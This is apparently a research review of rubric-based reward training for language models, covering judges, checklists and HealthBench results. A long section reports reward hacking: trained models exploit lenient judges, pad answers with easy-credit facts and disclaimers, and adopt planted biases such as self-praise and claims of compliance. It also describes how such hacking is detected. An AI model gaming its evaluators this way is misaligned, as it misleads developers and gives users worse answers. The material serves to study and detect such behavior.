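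Because only differences within the group count, a judge that marks every answer 0.1 too low doesn't affect training. The uniform harshness that lowered AI judges' agreement with human essay markers would cancel out. But small differences can have a large effect. Scores of 0.57, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.43 have a standard deviation of 0.05 and produce the same advantages as the four scores above. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this scaling favors questions where nearly all the answers are correct or nearly all are wrong. The scaling can also turn a judge's small error into a large update in the wrong direction. If all the answers tie, the model learns nothing from their scores.

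### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both working from reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the instructions' minimum of seven. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged them.

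One medical prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric's two essential criteria are applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150 units. Less important criteria are showing the calculation and explaining why a partial dose is safer.

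Some rubrics were less sensible. One science question asks about the solubility of boric acid and the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The reference answer is a single sentence that doesn't mention them, yet the rubric has seven criteria. One rewards explaining how "immulcifiers" change solubility, and none rewards pointing out the mistake.

The clearest results come from Gunjal and colleagues, who trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. In the rubric conditions below, the judge gave each response one score based on the whole rubric.

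| What the training judge had besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a language model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric raised the score by 12 points over rubric-free scoring, but a reference answer alone raised it by almost eight. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the reference answer, which is hard to accept when the scores are 32.0% and 31.7%. Apparently identical setups scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another, so a gap of about a point may be chance. The four-point gap between the best rubric and the reference answer is more convincing. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than those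 a language model wrote from reference answers.

Even a weak model could write useful rubrics. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote them without reference answers, the trained model scored 31.9%, compared with 34.2% when GPT-4o wrote them. The Qwen model was no larger than the one being trained, yet its rubrics raised the score by about eight points over using no rubric.

Changing the details of the rubric had a modest effect on the score. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised it from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about common mistakes left it at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

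Generic criteria, however, did poorly when Gunjal and colleagues used one fixed list for every prompt, asking whether the answer was correct, complete, concise and helpful. They attribute this to the list missing each prompt's requirements and typical mistakes. With such a list, the judge has to decide what "complete" means for a particular patient, which a specific rubric would largely spell out.

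### One score or a sum?

On the full HealthBench, the best rubric method beat rubric-free scoring by up to 31% in relative terms. Whole-rubric scoring did best overall, and Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* calls its lead over additive scoring small but consistent.

The weights may be part of the reason. For additive scoring, Gunjal and colleagues chose them by hand, giving 1.0 to an essential criterion, 0.7 to an important one, 0.3 to an optional one and 0.9 to avoiding a common mistake. The weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3, so an answer that met every criterion except the essential one of recommending the right dose would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. Yet under the instructions for writing the rubrics, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid. As in the chest-pain example, points from the other criteria make up for the missing one. A judge giving a whole-rubric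 score can avoid this.

Gunjal and colleagues say fixed sums may be brittle but are easier to interpret, and they leave the choice to developers. Later tests have had mixed results. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), for example, additive scoring led to higher raw HealthBench scores but lower length-adjusted ones.

### Do rubrics help weak judges most?

Training requires many verdicts, so a cheap judge is attractive. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model with four judges, each with and without rubrics. With the smallest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the trained model scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. This 4.7-point gain was the largest, but gains did not shrink steadily as judges grew. They were 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge, 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter one and 2.6 with GPT-4o mini.

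Rubrics also improved small judges' accuracy most when the judges had to pick the better of two medical answers. o3 made each worse answer by damaging one that clinicians had approved, for example by removing a safety warning. A rubric based on the good answer makes such damage easy to spot. Two answers that a model wrote independently may differ in ways the rubric doesn't cover, so the benefit could be smaller in practice.

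Newer evidence also suggests that a smaller judge model can be good enough if the rubrics are good. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge produced results competitive with those of a 235-billion-parameter judge and a version of Claude Sonnet when all three used the same rubrics. The Claude judge tended to reward longer answers.

### Checklists against reward models

Overall scores can also come from a reward model, which learns from preference data to give each answer a single number. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues compared two reward models with checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations.

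A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote each checklist by examining answers of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail, then gave each item a weight. The same model scored answers from 0 to 100 on every item, and short programs helped to check exact requirements, such as a keyword. The total score was the weighted average of the item scores.

Viswanathan and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, and tested it on five benchmarks. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model follows specific instructions. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often its answers to more general requests beat GPT-4's. The figures below for these two are adjusted for length or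 style.

| Source of the training scores | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 36.2 | 42.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 37.1 | 48.4 |
| Same judge without checklists | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 33.4 | 44.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 | 50.3 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 |

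Checklists were the only source of scores that improved the model on all five benchmarks. But the paper's title overstates this result, because Skywork did better on both general benchmarks. Checklists did better on tests of following specific instructions, which themselves measure how many stated requirements an answer meets.

The comparison with the same judge is the most informative for choosing a scoring method, and the model trained with checklists scored higher on every benchmark. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since only the checklist version used programs. Without them, the checklist-trained model still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, against 70.3 for the model trained with the judge and no checklist.

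In one example, the task was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments from several languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0. The model can't learn to prefer the correct translation when both answers get the same score.

The quality of the checklists mattered too. When the language model wrote them from the instruction without sample answers, the trained model scored 76.9 on IFEval, slightly below its starting score, and 72.8 on FollowBench. In early experiments, models also sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues took this as a sign of reward hacking, so they added a criterion to every checklist about whether the answer addressed the request directly.

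The reward models were better at predicting which of two answers people would prefer but were often worse for training, so a developer can't choose a training judge just by testing how well it grades finished answers. On safety questions, Skywork picked the preferred answer 93% of the time, compared with 71% for the checklists. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their method is no substitute for safety training.

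### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

In both studies, the model that wrote the rubrics received no feedback on whether they were useful. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with Rubric-ARM, which has two 8-billion-parameter models, a rubric writer and a judge. Both learn from pairs of answers labeled with the preferred one.

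Rubric-ARM trains a judge and a rubric writer in turns, holding one fixed while the other trains. The judge goes first. It reads a rubric and two answers, discusses each criterion, then makes one overall choice, and it earns a reward if it picks the preferred answer. The rubric writer earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the right choice. Rubric-ARM picked the preferred answer 74.8% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for a similar system whose parts trained separately. Training the rubric writer first lowered the figure to 72.4%, perhaps because an untrained judge gives it unreliable feedback.

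Rubric-ARM also produced better models. Xu and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, which raised the model's average across several benchmarks from 46.8 to 55.4. Training with RM-R1, a judge that reasons before it chooses but has no separately trained rubric writer, raised the average to 52.3. DPO training with Rubric-ARM beat Skywork's published results on AlpacaEval (42.5 against 41.5) and Arena-Hard (59.5 against 50.3), the two benchmarks where checklists had done worse.

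However, a rubric can predict preferences without describing the task well. If the preferred answers in the training data happen to use more bullet points, a criterion that rewards bullet points would make the judge more accurate, even though the user never asked for them. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026), who had both worked on Rubric-ARM, found evidence of this trade-off in a newer system. Training its rubric writer to predict preferences made the system more accurate but made its rubrics agree less with experts' rubrics. They also found that training a model with the most accurate of the rubric judges that compare two answers lowered its IFEval score and led it to add claims of compliance to its answers.

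### Which results don't depend on another rubric?

Much of this evidence is partly circular. In the main results of Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the trained models on HealthBench. If it overrates confident wording, for instance, training can teach a model to write confidently, and the test will score that as an improvement. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that training with weak judges can produce large gains that stronger judges don't confirm.

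GPT-4o mini judged answers in training for both models, so a shared judge doesn't by itself explain why rubrics beat rubric-free scores. The shared format is a bigger concern because HealthBench and the training rubrics both award points for specific content. A model may learn to include more of what rubrics typically list, which would raise its HealthBench score whether or not a patient would find the answer more useful.

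This objection doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model trained with the best rubric method scored 7% higher in relative terms than the model trained with rubric-free scoring. If the rubric-free model answered a third of the questions correctly, that would be a gain of a little over two percentage points. The advantage over scoring with a reference answer was smaller.

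IFEval avoids this problem too, because programs check whether an answer follows instructions, such as those about format. The checklist model scored 3.4 points higher on IFEval than the model trained by the same judge without checklists, but only 1.3 points higher than the starting model. Viswanathan and colleagues caution that slight differences on IFEval are probably noise. Rubric-ARM's GRPO model averaged 81.0, compared with 78.4 for the model trained with RM-R1. However, Liu and Wang's result shows that an accurate rubric judge doesn't guarantee a gain on this benchmark.

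*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* reports gains on four mathematics and science tests after training a model on rubrics drawn from technical documents. It compares the trained model only with its starting point, so the gains don't show that rubrics work better than overall scores. The tests can be scored without rubrics because their answers are easy to check, but this also makes them unlike the tasks that rubrics are for. A model that learns to answer more science questions correctly may not give better medical advice.

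Human readers could judge open-ended answers without a rubric. In a small blind test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), most human raters preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of cases and the starting model's in 8.7%; the rest were ties. Most AI judges preferred the trained model's answer in 63.3% of cases. The human raters were not experts, and they did not compare the trained model with one trained on overall scores.

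## How do models game a rubric they are trained on?

If a school pays teachers according to their students' test scores, scores may rise while teaching gets worse. Critics argue that teachers will drill the basic skills the test measures and neglect what it leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) turned this argument into a mathematical model and showed that rewarding one task makes people work harder at it and also draws effort away from their other tasks.

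Suppose a teacher spends 16 hours a week preparing lessons, and the value of the time spent on a skill is the square root of the hours, so each extra hour adds less. On a fixed salary, the teacher is willing to divide the time evenly, as the school asks. Eight hours on basic skills and eight on creative thinking are worth 2.83 each, or 5.66 in total. The school then offers a bonus for results in basic skills, and the teacher moves all 16 hours there. Basic skills are now worth 4, which is also the total, so the measured result has risen by 41% while the total has fallen by 29%. The bonus may also persuade the teacher to work longer, but it would take 32 hours on basic skills to get back to 5.66.

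Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered tasks that are both essential and impossible to measure. If a house is worthless unless the builder attends to detail, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price, with no bonus for finishing on time. A model learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every answer, so the closest AI developers can come to a fixed price is to stop training early.

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that a model has limited effort to divide among several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that training pulls the model toward whatever the evaluation rewards. They prove that the model will then put less effort into each unmeasured quality than an ideal model would.

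The loss may be small if the incentive is weak. If the bonus made the teacher value basic skills only twice as much as creative thinking, the teacher would spend 12.8 hours on basic skills and 3.2 on creative thinking, and the total would be 5% below the best possible. The proof also compares the trained model with an ideal one, not with the same model before training, so experiments are needed to show whether training on a rubric can leave a model worse than it started.

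### Separating the judge's errors from the rubric's gaps

In the most detailed experiment so far, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written criteria. The training judge gave its verdicts on the criteria in a batch, and the reward was the weighted sum of those verdicts.

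A model can earn undeserved points in this setup because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric doesn't mention what is wrong with the answer. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues used three reference judges from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. If the training judge and the reference judges disagree about the same answer under the same rubric, gaps in the rubric can't be the reason. The reference judges also compared answers with and without the rubric, and the training judge's errors can't explain any change in which answer they preferred.

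They ran each experiment with a weak training judge, GPT-4o mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge gave the same verdict as the majority of the reference judges 92% of the time. The weak judge did so 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science, where it wrongly passed a criterion in 20% of its verdicts and wrongly failed one in 4%. Generous errors are more dangerous in training than harsh ones because the model learns to repeat whatever earns points.

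### When the judge gives false credit

A rising score from the training judge can reflect real improvement, false credit or both. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked at what the model had just learned to get credit for. Every 25 training steps, they graded its answers to the same 300 test prompts and picked out the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the reference judges unanimously reject:

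exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria, with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. All three reference judges reject the criterion worth 3 and one of those worth 1, so the rate is 4/10, or 40%. If only two of them reject the criterion worth 5, it doesn't count as exploitation, which makes the measure cautious. (*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests a remedy, uses a simpler measure: the share of criteria that the training judge passes and one stronger judge rejects, whether or not the credit is new.)

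| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, most of the new credit late in training was false. A larger model didn't help. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate of false credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

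The rate can rise even if the model doesn't get better at fooling the judge. If the judge gives 20 false credits in every period while real gains become harder to find and fall from 31 to 11, the rate climbs from 39% to 65%. But the scores do show that training went wrong. In the medical run, the reference judges' average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

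Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, show a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that level. So even training with the weak judge improved the model, despite the later decline.

Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may be mistakes by the reference judges. When compared with a separate set of verdicts from medical and science experts, the strong judge and the reference judges all scored around 80 out of 100 for agreement, and the weak judge scored about 75. So the difference between the two training judges is more trustworthy than the claim that 15% to 21% of the strong judge's new credit in medicine was false.

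### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs and sorted them by the kind of mistake the judge made. One criterion in the medical rubrics requires an answer to state that the volume of plasma (the liquid part of blood) increases more than the mass of red cells during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table shows how an answer could wrongly earn this point through each kind of mistake.

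| Mistake | Share of false credits | What the answer might say |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a compound criterion that is only half met | 36% | Plasma increases more than red cells, with no mention of dilution |
| Treating implied content as stated | 35% | Mild anemia is common in pregnancy, from which the judge infers the cause |
| Accepting a loose match on the topic | 29% | Blood volume increases during pregnancy |

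The judge passed some half-met criteria even though it was explicitly instructed to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part. The main exception was for lists of examples introduced by words such as "including", where one example was enough. In one case, a judge passed an answer that made the required recommendation but didn't explain why it was necessary, which the criterion also required.

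The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from checking criteria in general, not from blind spots in one judge. That may be right, though GPT-5.4 wrote the description of every mistake and a smaller GPT-5.4 model sorted them. If those models tend to describe different mistakes in similar terms, the two judges' mistakes will look more alike than they are.

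These mistakes don't require the model to plan anything. A vague sentence about blood volume is easier to produce than a precise one about plasma and red cells. If the judge gives both the point, training doesn't favor the precise one.

### A signal for when to stop

Regular checks by three leading models are expensive, and the training judge's score doesn't help decide when to stop training if it keeps rising until the end. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap, which compares how the model writes from the question alone with how it writes when given the rubric.

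At each check, the model sees the rubric and writes ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. A program then calculates how likely the same model would have been to write those answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

A token is a word or part of a word. If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.48, the gap shrinks to −0.04. A gap near zero means that the model answers without the rubric much as it would with it, so it has absorbed the rubric's criteria.

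Answers written with the rubric make a good target because they score much higher on it. In medicine, the reference judges gave the untrained model an average of 0.75 when it could read the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised its score without the rubric above 0.38. The target stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, so the gap didn't shrink merely because the target got worse.

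In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reference judges' score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of that score's peak. In the medical run with the weak judge, the gap was smallest and the score highest at step 250. For the three model sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest left the reference judges' score at most 0.13% below its peak. Stopping where the training judge's score peaked left it 0.45% to 1.81% below, so even overtraining did limited harm by this measure.

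The gap can't be used to tell whether the rubric itself is a poor guide. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, which would normally be a reason to continue. But when the reference judges evaluated the medical run's answers without the rubric, they assessed them unfavorably.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubrics by comparing how two models answered 500 prompts. One was the untrained model, and the other had been trained on medical prompts with the strong judge. The reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

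| Rating without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Concision fell the most, and the answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. On the correctness scale, a 5 means one or two minor errors and a 3 means three or four incorrect claims, so the trained model's answers typically contained more mistakes.

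A stronger training judge reduced the drop in quality but didn't prevent it. In medicine, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model's answer won only 37.6% of the overall comparisons.

The judges did have general criteria, though none specific to the question. Their prompt listed completeness, correctness, concision, relevance and safety. They also had to count false claims and score an answer that listed many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they count heavily against a model whose answers have nearly tripled in length. If the judges had been asked only which answer was better, the majority for the untrained model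 might have been smaller.

No doctors or patients compared the answers either, and they might have judged the long ones more favorably, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* seemed to. So it is safer to conclude that the model's answers became more complete but less concise and less accurate, not that they became worse for everyone.

Correctness may have fallen mainly because answers made more claims, rather than because each claim was less reliable. As training went on, answers that met more of the criteria rewarding content also made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). But meeting those criteria was almost uncorrelated with the proportion of claims that were false (−0.01). A patient reading the longer answer would still come across more errors and have more text to search for the advice that matters.

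### Criteria that reward presence

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what the criteria give points for. A presence-based criterion gives points for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. An absence-based criterion gives points for avoiding something, such as a false statement. The researchers used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics.

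| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based, all | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Absence-based, all | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might be wrong, misleading or irrelevant. Disclaimers improved most, and they are probably the easiest points to earn, since a sentence telling the user to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

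Even a criterion against errors may do little to discourage them, because its points can be lost only once. One of the absence-based criteria requires an answer to contain no medically incorrect statements or contradictions. Suppose it is worth 4 points out of 100, and an answer has already lost them through one error. If the model adds ten statements, each with a one-in-five chance of earning 3 points and a one-in-ten chance of being false, then on average it gains 6 points and adds another false statement without losing any more points.

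Other studies support the idea that adding content raises scores. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios in Chinese. Scores rose by 0.058, out of a maximum of 1, for every extra 1,000 characters, with no training involved. Asking for detail changed the content as well as the length, so the figure doesn't show that length alone raises scores.

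*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) separates length from coverage more clearly. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher with all six judges. But one group of AI writers typically used about 520 characters per answer and another about 230, and their average scores were almost equal, at 0.87 and 0.88. The judges apparently rewarded the criteria an answer covered rather than its word count. If so, a model gains little from padding and much more from adding another relevant-looking fact.

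Developers can exploit a rubric by hand. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical AI system that its developers tuned for HealthBench Professional, which deducts points for length. They told the system to cut filler but never to drop doses, thresholds, warning signs or possible diagnoses, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. This shows that an answer can become shorter while keeping everything that earns points, though the shorter answers may well be better for doctors too.

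Training on rubrics doesn't always produce the sprawling answers that Mahmoud and colleagues saw. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that a model trained on rubric rewards wrote answers averaging 364 tokens, down from 683 before training, but warns that shorter answers don't rule out other shortcuts, such as repeating a template.

The presence-based explanation is plausible, but it rests on correlations. The share of presence-based criteria met, the length of the answers and the number of false claims all rose during training, which doesn't show that one caused another, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They also had the computing power for only one run in each condition, so they couldn't measure how much results vary by chance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that summing the criteria lets high scores on some make up for low scores on others.

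Mahmoud and colleagues found smaller declines when they tested the same model on HealthBench, where overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. They consider this consistent with their explanation, because presence-based criteria make up a smaller share of HealthBench's weight (76%). But the model had trained on the RubricHub rubrics in both cases, and the judges who rated quality saw neither set of rubrics. The balance of HealthBench's criteria can't have affected those ratings, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the questions themselves. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same prompts, with more weight on absence-based criteria for one of them.

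### Planting a bias to see when a model finds it

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's weaknesses the model will discover. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a weakness of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric, and the other checks only whether the answer has a particular feature that should earn nothing:

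reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

If the feature is self-praise, a poor answer with a rubric score of 0.4 receives a reward of 0.9 when it includes a statement that it fully meets the user's needs, and so beats an answer that scores 0.8 without self-praise. Because the rubric score and the bonus are separate parts of the reward, Wang and colleagues could pinpoint when the model began to exploit the bonus. They dated the start of hacking to the point where the bonus made up a clear part of the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

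Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of tasks about following instructions. On each, they tested four biases, which gave a bonus for certain words (such as "empower"), a warm tone, self-praise or a three-part format. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were the warm tone on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench, perhaps because the model rarely wrote that way on those tasks and so seldom received the bonus.

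| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

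The odds ratio compares the odds of a good answer having the feature with the odds of a poor one having it, before any hacking began. If 20% of good answers and 30% of poor answers praise themselves, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. On each dataset, the model found a bias sooner when its ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature of good answers spreads as training rewards those answers, and that the bonus then spreads it further. A feature of poor answers comes with lower rubric scores, which the bonus has to outweigh. The pattern is promising but not established, because each dataset had only three biases.

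After the model finds a bias, it seems to exploit it more slowly when the feature is harder to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the three-part format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly once hacking had begun, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference to how fast it spread.

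The last column of the table gives HealthBench scores for the first three runs and scores on IFBench, a test of following instructions, for the others. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3. All six hacked models scored lower than the models trained without a planted bias, and four scored lower than the untrained model. Self-praise was the most damaging bias on both datasets and the last one the model learned to exploit. This happened after step 400 each time, so a developer who had stopped monitoring by then would have missed it.

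On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers without a task-specific rubric, some hacked models lost little or nothing. Judges without rubrics can also be gamed, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the planted preferences.

CHERRL's bonus is larger and more consistent than most natural biases, and each run had only one such bonus. It also covers only a judge that rewards the wrong things, so it can't show how models exploit a gap in the rubric. CHERRL is mainly useful for testing methods of detecting hacking, because the step at which hacking starts is known. Wang and colleagues gave several detectors the training logs without revealing the bias or the separate parts of the reward. A monitor that examined 16 steps one at a time detected no hacking in three of the six runs. An AI agent that could compare early answers with late ones detected hacking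 in all six, and its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps. A single answer that ends by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more looks normal, and the problem becomes visible only when nearly every answer ends that way.

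## Should criteria be added up or weighed as a whole?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment, and the formulas have usually predicted at least as well. That record is the best argument for adding up criteria. But the people in those studies weren't adjusting to the formula over hundreds of rounds, as a model does in training. When researchers trained a model on a sum of medical criteria, its answers met more criteria but were much less suited to the people asking. Training on one overall score, from a judge who had read the same criteria, did less harm. But an overall score doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria.

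### The case for formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared how well clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted outcomes such as success in training, return to crime or recovery from mental illness. The rules did as well or better in nearly every study. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%.

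The gap can be larger in hiring. Kuncel and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, found that formulas' predictions correlated with later job performance at .44 and experts' overall judgments at .28.

Adding up criteria can predict better than holistic judgment even when the weights aren't right. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes judges who predicted graduate students' grades from ten pieces of information. Their predictions had an average correlation of .33 with the real grades. Adding up the same information with equal weights gave a correlation of .60, slightly higher than the .57 from weights fitted to earlier data.

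Some algebra shows why equal weights do so well. Suppose an ideal formula counts one test score twice as much as another, and a lazy formula counts them equally. If both scores are on the same scale and r is the correlation between them, the two formulas' results correlate at:

(3 + 3r) / √((5 + 4r)(2 + 2r))

When r is .5, this comes to .98, so the simpler formula ranks people almost exactly as the ideal one does. Applicants who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so it hardly matters which test counts more. The figure drops to .87 when r is −.5, because weights matter more when doing well on one test goes with doing badly on the other.

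Formulas are also consistent, while an expert may weigh the same facts differently from day to day, and two experts may weigh them differently from each other, as Jönsson and Balan suspected of the teachers in their study. *Comparing Holistic and Disaggregated Ratings in the Evaluation of Scientific Presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) extended the argument from predicting outcomes to judging quality. Its results favored rating the parts of a talk separately over giving one overall rating.

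Meehl did allow for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight, and a clinician learns that he has just broken his leg, the clinician should ignore the formula. In the chest-pain example, failing to mention an ambulance is a similar exception and should outweigh everything else in the answer. But experts see exceptions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula worsen more of its predictions than they improve.

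All of this evidence comes from settings where the formula doesn't change what it measures. An applicant may study for a test, but a model in training is adjusted hundreds of times based on the formula's output. This can break the correlation between criteria that makes a simple sum work. If a model learns to collect easy points without getting better at the hard ones, a high score on the easy criteria is no longer good evidence of how it does on the rest.

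### Same criteria, different combination

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed how they were combined. The researchers trained three copies of the small model Qwen3-4B with each reward, on medical prompts from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues had used.

They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the criteria used in training. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training. One example is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both. It agreed with physicians slightly less than they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

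| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Sum of all criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with critical criteria counted three times | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
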